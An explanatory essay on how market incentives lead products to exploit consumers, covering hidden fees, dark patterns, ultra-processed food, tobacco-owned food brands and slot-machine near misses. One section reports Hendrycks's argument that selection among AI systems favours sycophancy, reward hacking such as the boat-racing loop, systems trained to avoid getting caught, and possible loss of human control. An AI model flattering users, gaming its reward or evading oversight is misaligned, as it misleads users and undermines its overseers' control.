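# How commercial incentives lead products and AI systems to manipulate consumers

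## Why a seller can profit from a customer's mistakes

Economists usually assume that a voluntary sale leaves both sides better off. When someone buys a coffee, they want it more than the money they hand over, the seller would rather have the money, and either could have refused. This reasoning depends on the buyer knowing roughly what the coffee is, what it costs and whether they want it. If the buyer is wrong about any of this, the sale can leave them worse off, and a seller who profits from the mistake has a reason not to correct it.

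Lawyers, economists and psychologists have studied such sales for decades, in markets from cigarettes to bank accounts, and more recently on online platforms that use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide what each visitor sees. They disagree about how common these sales are, whether anyone has to intend them, and how much competition between sellers protects the customer.

### Manipulation and harm

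Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's mistakes, weaknesses or ignorance instead of giving them reasons or accurate information. A dealer who tells a buyer that a car has weak brakes is giving a reason, but one who waits until the buyer has agreed to spend $25,000 before mentioning a $900 stereo is counting on $900 looking small by comparison. Online sellers can also manipulate people through dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they did not intend or would not otherwise make. For example, an airline's payment page may have the travel insurance box already ticked.

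A purchase is harmful if the customer, informed and thinking clearly, would not have spent the money or time on it. A traveller whose bank card already covers the trip is harmed by overlooking the airline's pre-ticked insurance box, but one who needs cover and has none may benefit from overlooking it. So proving manipulation does not prove harm. Harm can also occur without manipulation, as when someone buys a treadmill on honest advice and never uses it.

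Some mistakes concern the customer's own future behavior. Present bias means giving the present so much extra weight that one later regrets the choice. Suppose a shopper counts anything that happens after today at half its value, and a cake would bring 6 units of pleasure at once and 10 units of discomfort the next week. The day before, both effects are in the future, so the shopper weighs 3 against 5 and decides to skip the cake. At the counter, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, so the shopper weighs 6 against 5 and buys it.

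Sophisticated customers foresee hidden costs and their own future behaviour, while naive customers do not. For example, a sophisticated customer who knows they will buy cake if they pass the bakery takes another street home. The same person can be sophisticated about hotel minibars and naive about phone contracts, so the terms do not describe general intelligence.

A seller can profit from customers' mistakes without knowing any psychology. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares a measured result. The airline could show half its visitors the ticked box and half an empty one, then keep whichever page brings in more money. It could not tell from revenue alone which travellers wanted insurance and which missed the box.

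### Telling harm from bad taste

In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the Nobel laureates George Akerlof and Robert Shiller thought that an observer could often see the harm directly. They wrote that people make decisions that "NO ONE COULD POSSIBLY WANT". One of their opening examples was Cinnabon, which sells iced cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping malls, where the smell reaches people who hadn't planned to eat one.

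This did not persuade their critics. The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for the website Econlib, pointed out that nobody mistakes a cinnamon roll for kale and that most people who smell the rolls keep walking. He wanted an objective way to distinguish satisfying customers from manipulating them, and did not find one in the book. David Gordon argued in *Economists for the Nanny State* (2016) that smokers' not wanting cancer doesn't show that they didn't want to smoke, unless a real preference requires liking every foreseeable consequence of one's choice. Alex Tabarrok wrote in *A Phool and His Money* that he goes to the supermarket partly for the unplanned purchases that Akerlof and Shiller treat as a trap.

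The critics are right that an observer's distaste for a purchase does not prove it was a mistake. Better evidence has to come from customers, and researchers can start by asking buyers, some weeks later, whether they would make the same purchase again. But regret depends partly on how things turned out, so someone who bought sensible insurance and had an uneventful trip may feel the money was wasted. Regret can also miss real mistakes, because people defend their past choices to themselves and a customer who never discovers an overcharge has nothing to regret.

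Choices people make with full information are harder to dispute. If people buy a product when its fee is out of sight but decline it when they see the fee, they had not accepted the fee. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which MBA students avoided mutual funds with high management fees only when the experimenters showed them the fees plainly. But there may be no neutral way to inform people. The legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (1999), describe research by Weinstein and Klein on public health campaigns in which a list of worst-case risk factors made people more optimistic about their own risk, because they compared themselves with an imaginary person who did everything wrong. Information also does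 little to identify harm from temptation, since many smokers already know the risks.

Customers' willingness to pay for restraint is strong evidence that temptation leads them into mistakes. Someone who buys an app that locks their phone at ten in the evening is paying to have fewer options, which makes little sense unless they expect to choose badly. This measure misses naive customers, who see no need for the lock, so a lack of demand for restraint does not show a lack of harm. It also assumes that a person's plans in the morning should count for more than their wish to scroll at night. Tabarrok asks why the impulsive self should always be overruled, and wonders whether some monkeying around belongs in a good life.

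Harm that rests on ignorance is much easier to establish than harm that rests on weak will. The critics partly accept this. Kling grants that most people choosing a mortgage cannot make the best choice from the information they receive, and that sellers could exploit them. Tabarrok's remarks on credit add the caution that harm depends on the particular purchase rather than on the product itself. He cites a study by Adair Morse, which found that payday loans, despite their terrible reputation, helped people with little access to other credit avoid foreclosure after natural disasters.

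### Why sellers find the mistakes

By the late 1990s, legal scholars were applying psychological research on bias to many areas of law, from contracts to employment discrimination. Those who wrote about dangerous products used it to debate whether consumers underestimate or overestimate the risks. Hanson and Kysar argued that both sides had overlooked the seller by treating biases as fixed. They pointed out that a manufacturer controls the packaging, advertising, price display and shelf placement, and can use them to bring out whichever bias suits it.

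They compared a manufacturer to a psychologist running a survey. To predict whether the framing of the questions will sway the people taking it, you could study those people, but it would be quicker to ask what the psychologist hopes to find, because the psychologist wrote the questions. Similarly, a manufacturer decides how its product is presented, and it hopes customers will think the product is safer, better or cheaper than it is, because they will then pay more.

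Consumers' biases are systematic, so a seller can learn to predict them. A seller who exploits them earns more than one who does not, so competitors eventually have to do the same or lose business. Sellers need not know any psychology, because competition would reward a profitable practice even if someone had discovered it by accident. Hanson and Kysar therefore wrote that sellers would exploit biases "whether by design or not", though this argument about selection has its own difficulties.

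They used the same reasoning to answer two common complaints about the psychological research. The first is that biases are rare in ordinary life, to which they replied that sellers will seek out the rare occasions. Most people seldom judge a price by comparing it with a larger one, but they do when buying a car, and a salesperson offering them a stereo knows this. The second complaint is that biases appear mainly in artificial laboratory settings. They replied that a supermarket is also an artificial setting, designed by people with more money at stake than any psychologist. In one of their anecdotes, Campbell's reportedly found that shelving its soups out of alphabetical order raised sales by six percent, presumably because shoppers looking for tomato came across clam chowder.

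Anecdotes like the one about the soup establish little alone, because some of those shoppers may have been glad to have the chowder. Hanson and Kysar called their evidence modest and left most of it to a companion article on supermarkets, advertising and, above all, the cigarette industry. They also declined to predict which biases sellers would exploit in which market. They had a good reason to expect exploitation somewhere. But their claim about how much there would be, that "only firms that capitalize on consumer cognitive anomalies survive", was far stronger than that reason supports.

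### The phishing equilibrium

Akerlof and Shiller reached a similar conclusion by applying the ordinary economic idea of equilibrium to human weaknesses. They use "phish" to mean getting someone to do something that serves the phisher's interest and not their own. Their illustration, quoted by Lambert Strether in *Angling for Dollars* (2015), is the supermarket checkout, where the queues are nearly always about the same length because each arriving shopper joins the shortest one. Similarly, when a line of business is unusually profitable, investors enter it until it no longer is. A human weakness that nobody has yet exploited is an opportunity of this kind, so somebody will exploit it. In the resulting "phishing equilibrium", every chance to make more than the ordinary profit from a weakness has been taken.

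The character of any particular seller therefore matters less than one might think. Victoria Finkle, reviewing the book for Washington Monthly, quotes its remark that if an airport had no stall selling Cinnabons, or something like them, "one would open soon". If a scrupulous baker turned down the site, another seller would take it. This makes the role of intent in the theory uncertain. Strether noticed that a 2013 presentation by the same two economists had defined phishing as the professional behaviour of large organisations, designed to exploit consumers. The book's definition refers only to who gains and who loses, without mentioning the seller's size or any design to exploit.

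Kling thought the theory proved too much. If phishers enter wherever there is money to make and their victims cannot resist, everyone should by now have an empty bank account and a house full of quack remedies. This overstates the checkout argument. Akerlof and Shiller claim that sellers use up the profitable opportunities for phishing, but they don't suggest that every sale offers one, and they say that they admire markets. Kling also complained, fairly, that the book gives no criteria for telling which markets will have a lot of phishing and which will have little. The economist Noah Smith, who liked the central idea, had the same reservation in a *Book review* on the blog Noahpinion (2017), where he asked what makes phishing more or less common and how anyone would measure it.

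For one important kind of exploitation, the hidden charge, Gabaix and Laibson had worked out a criterion nine years earlier.

### A model of shrouded prices

A shrouded price is a fee or add-on cost that the seller could display early but keeps out of view. Gabaix and Laibson asked why competition doesn't eliminate these prices. It should if customers are fully rational, because they would expect any hidden price to be high. Hotels with reasonable charges would publish them to escape suspicion, then hotels with middling charges would do the same, until only the hotels with the highest charges still hid them.

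Now suppose some guests are naive, or "myopic" in Gabaix and Laibson's term. They compare room prices and do not think about the add-on, say parking, until they arrive. Sophisticated guests expect the add-on to be expensive and arrange to do without it, which takes some effort. The hotel cannot tell the two groups apart when they book.

Suppose a room costs a hotel 100 to provide and the add-on costs it nothing. The hidden price of the add-on is 20, a guest can avoid it with 5 worth of money or inconvenience, and half the guests are naive. The naive guests pay the 20 and the others avoid it, so the hotel collects an average of 10 per guest. Competing hotels use that money to undercut one another on the room price, which everybody looks at, and it falls by 10, to 90.

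| | Room price | Add-on, or cost of avoiding it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive guest, hotel with the hidden price | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Sophisticated guest, same hotel | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Any guest, hotel with open prices | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The naive guest pays 10 above cost, while the sophisticated guest ends up 5 below it. The hotel makes 10 on each naive guest and loses 10 on each sophisticated one, so on average it breaks even.

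Suppose an honest rival charges 100 for the room, includes parking, and runs advertisements saying so and warning guests about the extras at other hotels. Suppose also that the campaign is free and every guest understands it. A naive guest who was about to pay 110 now knows about the trick. Moving to the honest hotel would cost 100, but staying put and parking down the road costs 95, so the guest stays. The honest hotel gains no business, and its rival's profitable customer has become unprofitable. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Educating customers helps them but doesn't help any firm, so no firm does it, even when it costs nothing.

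The general condition takes one line. Write α for the naive share of guests, *p* for the price of the add-on and *e* for the cost of avoiding it. Competition takes α*p* off the room price. An informed guest at the hotel with the hidden price therefore pays the cost of the room, minus α*p*, plus *e*, while an honest hotel has to charge the full cost. The informed guest stays if α*p* is greater than *e*, that is, if

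α > *e* / *p*

In the example, the threshold from the paper's main proposition is 5/20, or a quarter. Half the guests are naive, so the trick survives. If only one guest in five were naive, the discount on the room would shrink to 4, informed guests would pay 101 at the hotel that hides its price, and an honest rival could win them over by charging 100. Gabaix and Laibson find that hotels in that position display their prices. The add-on then falls to 5, which guests no longer bother to avoid. The room sells for 95, so everyone pays 100.

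When the condition is met, hidden pricing *can* persist, but in part of the range above the threshold open pricing is also stable, so a market might settle on either. If the add-on costs the hotel something to supply, that cost is subtracted from both *e* and *p*, which lowers the threshold and makes hiding easier to sustain. The formula applies only to charges that a customer can avoid. When nobody can avoid a fee, all guests pay it and competition returns the full amount through a lower room price. In the paper's model, hotels still hide such a fee as long as some naive guests would miss the announcement.

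In this model the hotel makes no extra profit from the hidden charge, because competition passes all the money on, mostly to the guests who know to park down the road. Yet the hotel cannot drop the charge without raising the room price to 100, and naive guests comparing room prices would then book elsewhere at 90. Managers will therefore post the same prices whether or not they like the practice. The charge harms naive guests, who pay 15 more than sophisticated ones for the same night. It also causes a smaller pure waste, because sophisticated guests take trouble to avoid a service that costs nothing to provide.

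The model cannot show how many markets meet the condition, so that has to be measured. Gabaix and Laibson proposed asking customers, when they buy a product, how much they expect to pay in the end. They cited a finding that only 3 percent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

### When competition and reputation protect the customer

The standard objection to all these arguments is that cheating is bad for business. Customers who feel cheated go elsewhere and tell their friends, magazines test products, and honest rivals advertise. Kling believes that in many markets competition, social norms and regulation together leave mostly decent firms in business. A Cato Institute review of Akerlof and Shiller's book adds that buyers who are responsible for their own bargains learn to bargain better. Gordon argues that as long as someone might expose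 a trick at any time, Akerlof and Shiller have not proved that there is a phishing equilibrium.

Gordon asks too much of a proof, because an equilibrium requires only that nobody gains by acting differently, and the hotel example shows that whoever exposes the practice may gain nothing. The alert guests in the example benefit at the expense of the inattentive ones, so they have no reason to complain. This undercuts the idea, which one might draw from Tabarrok's reminder that not everyone is a fool, that alert customers keep sellers honest for everyone else.

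Repeat purchases are a more serious obstacle to this strategy because customers learn. Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to a customer who chooses a firm once and then meets the add-on many times, as with a bank account and its penalty fees. With the earlier numbers and four occasions on which the fee of 20 can arise, a sophisticated customer spends 5 each time to avoid it, or 20 in all. If naive customers pay the fee once before learning to avoid it, it brings in an average of 10 per customer. That funds too small a discount to keep sophisticated customers, so an honest bank can attract them. If naive customers pay three times, the discount is 30 and the bank can keep using hidden fees. If they pay twice, sophisticated customers are indifferent between the two banks. Repeat business therefore protects customers when they learn early, before they have paid most of the fees.

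There is some evidence that customers learn to avoid such fees. Gabaix and Laibson cite work by Agarwal and colleagues showing that bank customers incur fewer of them the longer they have held an account. But new customers keep arriving, people forget about small charges, and banks introduce new ones. Gabaix and Laibson suspect that each fee starts out hidden and expensive, then gradually becomes better known and cheaper, while the practice of hiding fees continues.

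How quickly users learn also determines the outcome in a quite different model, from *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023). An online platform offers a user one product at a time. Some of the bad products are "glossy", meaning that something about them, perhaps an attractive look or a delayed drawback, temporarily hides that they are bad. The platform can tell which products are glossy from data on similar users, and the user doesn't realise this. When the gloss wears off quickly, the platform's knowledge makes users better off on average, because promoting a bad product earns little before the user notices, and the platform does better by steering people to good ones. When the gloss lasts, the same knowledge makes users worse off and raises the platform's profits. A larger range of products then harms users further, because the platform has more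 glossy ones to choose from. The model is theoretical and has not been tested on data, but it gives a usable answer to Smith's question about what makes phishing more or less common.

Hanson and Kysar concede that concern for reputation does a good deal to restrain sellers. A popular restaurant could charge more on a busy night and still fill its tables, but it usually doesn't, because regular customers remember the normal price and would resent the increase. Drawing on the economist Richard Thaler, Hanson and Kysar then list ways a seller can avoid this resentment by making the price harder to compare with the one customers remember. The seller can print a high "suggested retail price" to shift the customer's idea of what is normal, fold the mark-up into a package (such as Super Bowl tickets sold with flights and a hotel), or sell in a size that customers can't compare with others, as cinemas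 do with sweets.

The objection therefore holds where customers can judge what they got soon after paying, where they buy often or can consult someone who has, and where an honest seller keeps the customers it informs. Bread meets these conditions, as do the golf lessons in Gordon's example, which promise to take twenty strokes off a player's game and visibly do not. In a passage that Gordon quotes against them, Akerlof and Shiller concede that buyers mostly get what they expect where they can measure quality. The objection fails where the customer's loss comes late or in small amounts, where each customer buys once, and where informed customers do better by staying with the deceptive seller.

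Reputation protects customers least against temptation, as Akerlof and Shiller also say. A product's reputation depends on whether it delivers what it promised. Cinnabon's rolls are, by all accounts, delicious, and its good name helps bring back travellers who had resolved not to have another.

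## How markets may select for exploitative products, with packaged food as the example

A bakery could arrive at a roll like Cinnabon's without anyone intending to overcome travellers' self-control. It would only have to try different recipes and keep the ones that sold best, while rival bakeries copied its successes. After enough rounds, people would find the rolls very hard to resist, and the bakers might not know why. Selection here means that sellers keep and copy the versions of a product that do better on a commercial measure and drop the others. If selection is strong enough, a product can come to exploit a weakness that none of its makers understood.

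### Selection without understanding

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can predict what firms do even when managers cannot know which decision will bring the most profit, because firms that make profits stay in business and those that make losses close, whether the survivors were clever or lucky. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one of them. An observer who knew which road had the petrol stations could predict where the traffic would be, although none of the travellers had planned anything.

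He then added some deliberate behaviour by having firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Because they copy imperfectly, a firm occasionally stumbles on an improvement, which others then copy. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

Small advantages add up quickly in a process like this. Suppose half the snacks on sale are soft and half are crunchy, and that for every new product modelled on a crunchy snack, manufacturers launch 1.3 modelled on a soft one. If the new products replace the old, soft snacks make up 57 percent of the market after one round and 93 percent after ten. Biologists have a general rule for this, the Price equation. When copies are faithful, it reads

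change in average *z* = cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

where *z* measures some trait, *w* is the number of copies that each product leaves, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when products with more of the trait leave more copies. In the example the covariance is 0.075 and the average *w* is 1.15, so the soft share rises by about 0.065 in the first round.

The formula does not include harm to the customer. Whether selection makes the market better or worse for people depends on whether the versions that sell best are better or worse for them. Graham (2010) made this point about technology in general in *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*. He thought the process that concentrated opium into heroin also cures diseases, since both give people more of what they want. The problem arises with things people want but wish they did not want. The selection argument therefore requires a reason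 to expect more harmful products to sell better.

One reason comes from the study of animals. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that birds preferred to sit on an oversized dummy egg over a real one. In the wild a larger egg is usually a better one, so this preference had served the birds well until an experimenter made an egg larger than they would normally encounter. The blog post *The age of superstimuli* (2018) applies this idea to people, defining a superstimulus as, roughly, a much-amplified version of something we evolved to respond to.

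*Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that competition between sellers can favor unhealthy food. A chocolate bar has more concentrated sugar and fat than anything our ancestors ate. Taste once helped people find nourishing food, but manufacturers can now profit from taste alone because nobody can taste whether a food is healthy. Each seller gains by making its product "5% more tempting" than the leading competitor's, and this incentive persists even after the product starts to hurt people.

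Yudkowsky and Graham wrote essays that offer examples, not measurements. In Alchian's argument, a firm needs only some profit to survive, so a scrupulous firm can last as long as it covers its costs. Hanson and Kysar later made the stronger claim that only firms that exploit biases survive, which is hard to reconcile with Alchian's argument. Alchian also warned that survival may be due to luck. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, and each pair played until the winner of the first toss lost the lead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing ten years later. Similarly, a snack that has sold for a century may have been lucky, and some of its features may not have helped it sell.

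He also doubted that firms could improve steadily by trial and error, because conditions change between attempts and the manager cannot tell what caused the result. An A/B test removes much of this difficulty by running both versions at the same time on similar customers. Selection should therefore be more precise on a website than on a supermarket shelf.

### Cigarettes and ultra-processed food

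Americans took up cigarettes in large numbers after James Duke's company automated cigarette rolling in the late 1800s, according to *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics*, a study of how US consumption of cigarettes, sugar and prescription opioids fell. Duke did not need to know anything about nicotine to see that people bought more cigarettes when smoking was convenient. Deliberate engineering later replaced this kind of market selection, when manufacturers who understood nicotine adjusted its levels specifically to keep people smoking, as *The battle over "food addiction"* recounts.

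The same paper argues that food companies have done much the same with sugar. Food is a harder case than tobacco, because everyone has to eat and most foods do some good. The debate centres on ultra-processed foods, such as crisps, fizzy drinks and many ready meals, which are industrial formulations made mostly of cheap refined ingredients and additives. Manufacturers can vary the sugar, salt, fat or texture of these products, offer the versions to tasters or shoppers, and keep the one people like or buy most. The advocacy paper *Ultraprocessed Food* reports that 74 percent of the items in American grocery shops contain added sugar and gives the industry's reason as "when they add it, we buy more", which a company could learn from its sales figures alone.

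Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, tested whether ultra-processed food makes people eat more. They admitted 20 adults to a research ward at the US National Institutes of Health, where each person spent two weeks on ultra-processed food and two on unprocessed food, in random order. The staff offered each person about twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals offered in the two diets had nearly the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

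People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other one. They gained 0.9 kilograms over the two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other.

Participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant, which is evidence against the idea that people eat more of these foods because they taste irresistible. However, they gave the ratings after the first bite, so enjoyment may have differed later in the meal. Hall and colleagues suggest other explanations. People ate the ultra-processed food faster, perhaps because it was softer and easier to chew. Excluding drinks, it had about 85 percent more calories per gram. It also contained slightly less protein, and if people eat until they have had enough protein, this could account for up to half of the difference in calories eaten.

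These explanations fit the selection argument better than the chocolate bar does. Ultra-processed ingredients are cheap and keep well. Hall and colleagues estimated that the ingredients for a week of ultra-processed meals at 2,000 calories a day cost $106, compared with $151 for unprocessed meals. A manufacturer that selected only for low cost and long shelf life could end up with soft, dense food that people overeat, without testing for overeating. The trial cannot confirm this, because it was not designed to find the cause of the extra eating and did not cover how the products were developed.

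The trial's participants also ate free food in a hospital and could not choose their menus, so the trial did not measure what they would have bought. Their daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories with each day. The gap between the diets was still 459 calories a day in the second week, but nobody knows where it would have settled. In a later British trial, UPDATE, 55 people with overweight or obesity followed two diets that both met official healthy-eating guidelines. According to the review *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, they lost 2 percent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 percent on the ultra-processed one. Processing still seemed to matter, but people could lose weight on ultra-processed food if its composition was good enough.

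It is less certain whether all this leads to harmful purchases. Someone may know that crisps are fattening and want them anyway. But the people in Hall and colleagues' trial ate 500 extra calories a day of food they liked no better, and it is hard to see how they benefited. Outside the laboratory, ultra-processed food is also convenient and affordable, and a parent with forty minutes to make dinner may reasonably care more about that than about the extra calories.

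### What the food companies knew

Tobacco companies owned some of the largest American food companies from 1980 to 2001. Philip Morris owned Kraft and General Foods, and R.J. Reynolds owned Nabisco. If the companies that had engineered cigarettes also engineered snacks, those snacks would have been the result of deliberate design rather than blind selection.

*US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system* (Fazzino, Jun and colleagues, 2023) compared 105 foods from tobacco-owned brands with 587 others. A food counted as hyper-palatable if it passed thresholds for a combination of nutrients, such as fat and salt. Between 1988 and 2001, foods from tobacco-owned brands were 29 percent more likely than the others to pass the thresholds for fat and salt, and 80 percent more likely to pass those for carbohydrates and salt. By 2018, hyper-palatable foods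 were common whether or not a tobacco company had once owned the brand.

Fortune (2023) reported that the tobacco companies might have reformulated the products they bought, but the data also allow that they bought brands that were already hyperpalatable. The comparison begins in 1988, when tobacco companies had been in the food business for some years, so it doesn't clearly show what the brands were like before the takeovers. The levelling-out by 2018 looks like competitors copying a success, but cheaper fat and starch could also have pushed every company in the same direction. The comparison also covers what was in the foods but not how well they sold, and sales are what the market would have selected for. Fazzino was careful about intent, saying "We can't really say from this data" in the KU Life Span Institute's *Study Shows Food from Tobacco-owned brands more 'hyperpalatable' than competitors'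 food*.

Company archives are better evidence of intent. NPR's *Big tobacco hooked us on ultra-processed foods* describes a set of papers on the subject that the *American Journal of Public Health* published in June 2026. Laura Schmidt of the University of California, San Francisco, studied the development of Lunchables, the boxed lunches for children, and found that Philip Morris took the flavour technology that had made low-nicotine cigarettes palatable and used it on low-fat cheese and processed meat. According to Fazzino, the tobacco companies had also sold "light" cigarettes to smokers who worried about their health, and they developed "light" foods expressly to keep customers who might otherwise have stopped buying. A trade association for food manufacturers replied that its members follow the safety standards of the US Food and Drug Administration and give consumers the information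 they need.

A company may know only that a version of its product sells, or it may also know why, or even that the product harms buyers. The cigarette makers who adjusted nicotine knew why their product sold. The makers of "light" foods knew their customers' worries and designed products with those worries in mind. In the case of Lunchables, the archives show that Philip Morris knew how to make low-fat cheese taste better. Any food company would want to know this, and it does not establish that Philip Morris expected to harm anyone. There is no comparable evidence that anyone was trying to cause overeating with the soft texture and high energy density that may explain Hall and colleagues' result, so these features are the best candidates for blind selection. But the lack of documents is weak evidence of innocence, because the archives researchers have searched came from tobacco companies,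 and most food companies were never owned by a tobacco company.

In December 2025, the San Francisco City Attorney sued several large food companies. The complaint alleges that they colluded "with the intent of hacking human biological instincts and processes" (Ludwig, 2026, *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*). Ludwig, an obesity specialist, thinks that metabolic effects are needed to explain the link between ultra-processed foods and disease, so a case based on tastiness may be wrong about how these foods cause harm. The case was still in a California state court in August 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit*).

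A Philadelphia judge in mid-2026 rejected, for the second time, a private lawsuit comparing the food industry to the tobacco industry (O'Brien, 2026, *'Woefully deficient' case over UPFs again refused by Phila. judge*). Zimmerman (2026), in *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive*, describes a ruling that a correlation between the rise of ultra-processed foods and an increase in childhood disease does not amount to causation. The population studies do have this weakness, because people who eat a lot of ultra-processed food may also smoke more, exercise less and earn less. The review *Ultra-Processed Foods Controversy* warns that statistical adjustment cannot be relied on to remove all such differences.

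### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the same process will shape AI. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Members of a population must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems vary because different companies build them and adapt them for different jobs. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse designs, data and training methods, even when they train a new system from scratch. Some systems spread more because customers prefer them and competitors copy them. Hendrycks gives the example of companies that saw TikTok's success and pushed addictive short videos on their own users.

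An AI system can spread by being useful or by only appearing useful. Developers often train chatbots by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Raters may reward answers that repeat their own false beliefs, so this training can favour sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Hendrycks also compares a company that tells its AI system never to break the law with one that tells its system not to get caught. The second system can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to earn more.

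Selection can act on a chatbot at more stages than on a snack. Before release, training repeatedly adjusts the chatbot to raise a score called the training objective. The company can then A/B test finished versions, and customers choose between companies.

Hendrycks goes on to conclude that selection will favour "selfish" AI systems and that humanity could lose control of its future to them. By selfish he means behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. This conclusion depends on AI systems working with little supervision and influencing the design of their successors, and he presents his story of how this happens as speculative. The narrower claim that commercial AI will drift towards whatever earns money, including manipulation where it is profitable, depends only on companies keeping the versions that earn more. Snacks and cigarettes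 are relevant to this narrower claim but are poor evidence about a loss of control.

### Objections to the argument

Unlike evolution, companies can look ahead. A manager who reads that a recipe makes people ill can withdraw it before the sales figures change. Alchian accepted this, and wrote that foresight is "sufficient" for success but "not necessary". Companies can also use foresight to exploit customers, as the "light" foods suggest. Hendrycks replies that if some developers show restraint, others will build less scrupulous systems and outcompete them. The strength of this reply depends on how much restraint costs. It is strong for a corner shop with thin margins and a close rival, which may be unable to give up a profitable trick. It is much weaker for a company that dominates its market, because loyal customers and spare money can let it give up such a trick for years.

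Another difference from evolution is that AI developers choose the training objective, so a company could train its chatbot to improve users' lives. Hendrycks answers that objectives tend to have loopholes. Researchers once trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for the score, and it learned to circle three targets forever, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. A developer can easily see that failure and change the reward. The problem is harder to notice when a chatbot is rewarded for users' approval, because flattery and good advice can both earn high ratings. Commercial pressure also affects the choice of objective, since a company that trains for users' long-term benefit has to pay to measure it, and people may use the product less in the short run. Still, AI developers have an option that cigarette makers never had. They can measure harm and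 train against it, so that the process that would have produced exploitation benefits users instead.

Customers can also learn to avoid temptation. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that people who find chocolate too tempting can choose to work in a building without a vending machine, and that in economists' models such self-control tends to be good enough unless people underestimate their own weakness. Another had never bought the online game *World of Warcraft* because he expected to become addicted to it, and pointed out that a game loses sales if enough people reason this way. Both readers are describing sophisticated customers, but naive ones do not see the need for such precautions, and in Hall and colleagues' trial the pleasantness of the food did not indicate how much people would eat.

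Learning can also be slow. Graham describes societies as developing "antibodies" to addictive products, and estimates that this took about a hundred years with cigarettes. He adds that avoiding new things is not enough, because a product can become more addictive while people are already using it, as the internet did for him. The hundred-year estimate is rough, but customs change much more slowly than apps, which a company can change every week.

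Law can change which products are profitable. In Alchian's example, moving the petrol to another road changes which travellers keep going, although none of them has changed course. A sugar tax or a large damages award likewise makes a different recipe the profitable one. This may be the best answer to the selection argument, and Hendrycks, who recommends regulation himself, agrees with much of it. But a rule helps only if companies can't easily evade it. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during US regulators' tests. Law also tends to arrive late. Yudkowsky thought that regulators advance their careers by attending to spectacular failures rather than to mild harms spread over many people, and the food lawsuits show how hard it is to prove such harm in court.

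### Questions to ask of each product

The selection argument is easy to overapply, because almost any successful product can look as if the market selected it for exploiting people. Four questions help test the argument.

1. What varied? There must have been different versions, and it matters whether they differed by accident or because a designer had a theory about the customer.
2. What measure did the selecting? It might be sales, time spent or users' ratings. The measure has to be something that the seller tracked and acted on, and the harmful versions have to have scored better on it.
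3. Who bore the harm? The measure may never register a loss that comes late, or one that falls on someone else or on a small group of heavy users.
4. What stopped it, if anything did? Customers may have learned, a competitor may have offered something better, the company may have held back, or a court or regulator may have stepped in. For cigarettes, Graham's answer is that customs changed first and made the legislation possible.

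## Slot machines and loot boxes

Slot machine makers have talked far more openly about their designs than food companies have. For *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years doing fieldwork in Las Vegas, where she interviewed people who build the machines and gamblers who cannot stop playing them.

From the 1890s, the standard slot machine had three mechanical reels. The player put in a coin and pulled a handle, and won if matching symbols stopped along a single line. Casinos put these machines in hallways and near lifts, mostly without stools, to occupy the companions of "real" gamblers at the card tables. Manufacturers added video screens in the 1970s and computer chips in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s the machines brought in twice as much money as all table games combined. A floor manager at one casino described the change to Schüll as "survival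 of the fittest" while workmen replaced old tables with new slot machines.

Casinos chose slot machines by how much revenue they brought in, and the industry came to believe that revenue depended on "time on device", meaning how long a player stays at a machine.

### Virtual reels and near misses

A slot machine with three mechanical reels of 22 stops each has 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 combinations, so a jackpot has to come up at least once in 10,648 plays on average, which limits the size of the prize. In 1984 Inge Telnaes patented a way around this limit, which *Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007) explains in detail. A computer picks a number from a longer "virtual reel" of, say, 64 stops, and the physical reel only displays the result. On one reel that Harrigan describes, a symbol called the double 7 filled 2 of the 22 physical stops but only 2 of the 64 virtual stops. If all three reels were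 like this, someone judging by the visible reels would expect three double 7s once in 1,331 spins, but they would come up once in 32,768.

Designers can also use virtual reels to produce near misses, in which a winning symbol stops just above or below the line that pays. In another of Harrigan's examples, the virtual reel had 72 stops and the top symbol had one of them. The designers assigned five stops to each of the two blank spaces next to that symbol. In 72 spins, the symbol would on average land on the line once and just miss it ten times.

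At a 1983 hearing held by Nevada's gambling regulators, rival manufacturers objected to virtual reels. The head of Bally's Nevada distributor wrote that the reels would visually mislead players. A lawyer for IGT called showing a jackpot symbol more often than the computer counted it "false advertising". Both companies also said they would build such machines if the regulators allowed it and, in Bally's case, the market demanded it. IGT's lawyer described the extra jackpot symbols as "a competitive advantage". The regulators approved virtual reels unanimously. By 1989, according to one commissioner, nearly every machine in the state produced some form of near miss.

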